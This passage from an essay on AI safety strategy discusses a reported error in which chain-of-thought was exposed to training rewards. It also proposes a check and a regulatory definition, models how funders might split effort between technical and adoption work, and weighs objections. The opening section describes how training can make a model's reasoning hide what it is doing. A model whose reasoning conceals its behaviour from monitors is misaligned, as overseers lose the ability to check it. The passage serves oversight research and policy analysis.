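But a company can break such a rule without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed the chain of thought to the scoring system in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had noticed a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6's training, but did not then prevent the larger one.

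Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring system sees. If 8 percent of samples were faulty, this check would have a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding a faulty one. The same check would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of catching the smaller error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Redwood Research estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

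Anthropic's safety arguments didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so the company had less reason to prioritise this. It also disclosed the errors, which allowed outsiders to criticise them. If Anthropic added the check to its frontier safety framework, California's SB 53 would require the company to carry it out.

The rule would also need a careful definition. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself and don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering. If so, ordinary training on answers could make the reasoning less open, even if the company never scored the chain of thought. A ban on scoring the chain of thought would not cover this, so regulators would also need a test of whether a model's reasoning still shows what it is doing.

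### A simple model for dividing effort

A funder with money for one more project might want to know which kind of work would help more. Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe requires a technical solution and also requires companies to adopt it. Researchers have a 0.5 chance of finding the solution in time, and companies have a 0.4 chance of adopting it. These numbers are invented, but they make the trade-off easier to see. The chance of success is

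0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

If a project could add 0.1 to either probability, technical work would raise the chance of success from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and work on adoption would raise it to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Work on adoption does slightly better because adoption is the less likely of the two. Technical work would be the better choice if the same money could raise its probability by more than 0.125. Doing both projects would raise the chance of success to 0.30, a little more than the two separate gains combined, because a solution is worth more when companies are likely to use it.

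This calculation treats the two chances as independent, but both probably depend on how hard the technical problem is. An easy problem is more likely to have a solution that companies can afford. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with chances of 0.8 and 0.6, or hard, with chances of 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the chance of success is higher:

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.26.

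Raising either chance by 0.1 in both cases gives the same gains as before, 0.04 for technical work and 0.05 for adoption. The comparison changes if extra research helps in only one case. Raising the technical chance from 0.8 to 1.0 when the problem is easy adds 0.06 overall. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 when the problem is hard adds only 0.02, because companies would probably not adopt the solution. So a funder should ask in which case extra research would help, as well as how much.

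Success may also not require both kinds of work, and work on adoption may give researchers more time. Each row of this table changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Chance of success now | After adding 0.1 to the technical chance | After adding 0.1 to the adoption chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success always needs both | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| There is a 30% chance that companies would adopt any solution without pressure, because it improves their products | 0.290 | 0.348 | 0.325 |
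| There is a 30% chance that limits on development would be enough without a technical solution | 0.260 | 0.288 | 0.325 |
| Work on adoption also delays dangerous AI, which adds 0.05 to the technical chance | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.275 |

In the third row, the adoption chance is the chance that companies accept either a technical solution or limits on development, whichever the situation requires. Technical work comes out ahead only in the second row. Whether companies would adopt a solution without pressure depends on what it does. They have good commercial reasons to make a model follow instructions, but fewer reasons to pay for protection against a rare disaster.

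The last row assumes that researchers can make good use of a delay. Gan made a similar assumption in a model of an AI race, where extra computing power speeds up safety learning only modestly. If that is roughly right, more research time could help more than a larger budget. A delay would help much less if researchers needed more advanced models that companies had agreed not to build.

The two fields have fairly similar numbers of staff, so it is hard to tell from size alone which is more neglected. People also can't move freely between them. A good cryptographer might contribute far more to one field than the other, regardless of what the average person would contribute to each.

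### Disagreements about priority

Some people think policy can only give technical researchers more time, because no law can make a model safe if nobody knows how to build a safe one. Amodei's case for pacing and Barnett and Scher's proposed halt both rest partly on this idea, since each is meant to provide that time.

This view is strongest when the danger is loss of control, and weaker for misuse and concentration of power, which better alignment wouldn't prevent. It also leaves out that companies would still have to pay to adopt whatever safety methods researchers discovered during the delay.

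Others worry that technical safety work without policy makes things worse. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made language models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful and helped turn ChatGPT into a successful product. Suppose a project adds 0.1 to the technical chance but removes 0.05 by speeding up development. The chance of success would then rise by only half as much, to 0.22. If the project removed more than 0.1, it would do harm overall.

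Technical work can also serve as public relations, if a company publishes safety research and then ignores it. Outsiders can partly test for this by asking what the company changed because of the research. Google's finding supports a practice that restricts Google's own training methods, so it does fairly well on that test. Cheng also points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals had no goal for alignment. The company does a lot of alignment research, but outsiders can't hold it to a goal that it hasn't stated.

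These are good reasons to choose projects carefully, but they don't apply equally to all technical research. Making a model more helpful is much more likely to speed up development than checking whether its reasoning is honest. Research that a company publishes for its reputation can still be useful to critics and regulators.

A more basic objection is that dividing the work into two fields is misleading. Jackson and colleagues found that technical and governance questions about risk modelling are "tightly coupled". For example, if a risk model depends on confidential records of a company's near misses, only someone with access to those records can check it. An engineer who chose the data on purely technical grounds could therefore make independent review impossible.

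The division is still useful for hiring, because drafting a law and training a model take different skills. But it can lead funders to overlook projects that help with both kinds of work. For example, a cheaper and more reliable test for dangerous abilities would help researchers see which safeguards work and make it harder for companies to say that testing is impractical. If such a project added 0.06 to each number in the simple model, the chance of success would rise to 0.56 × 0.46, or about 0.26, which is slightly higher than if it added 0.1 to either number alone.
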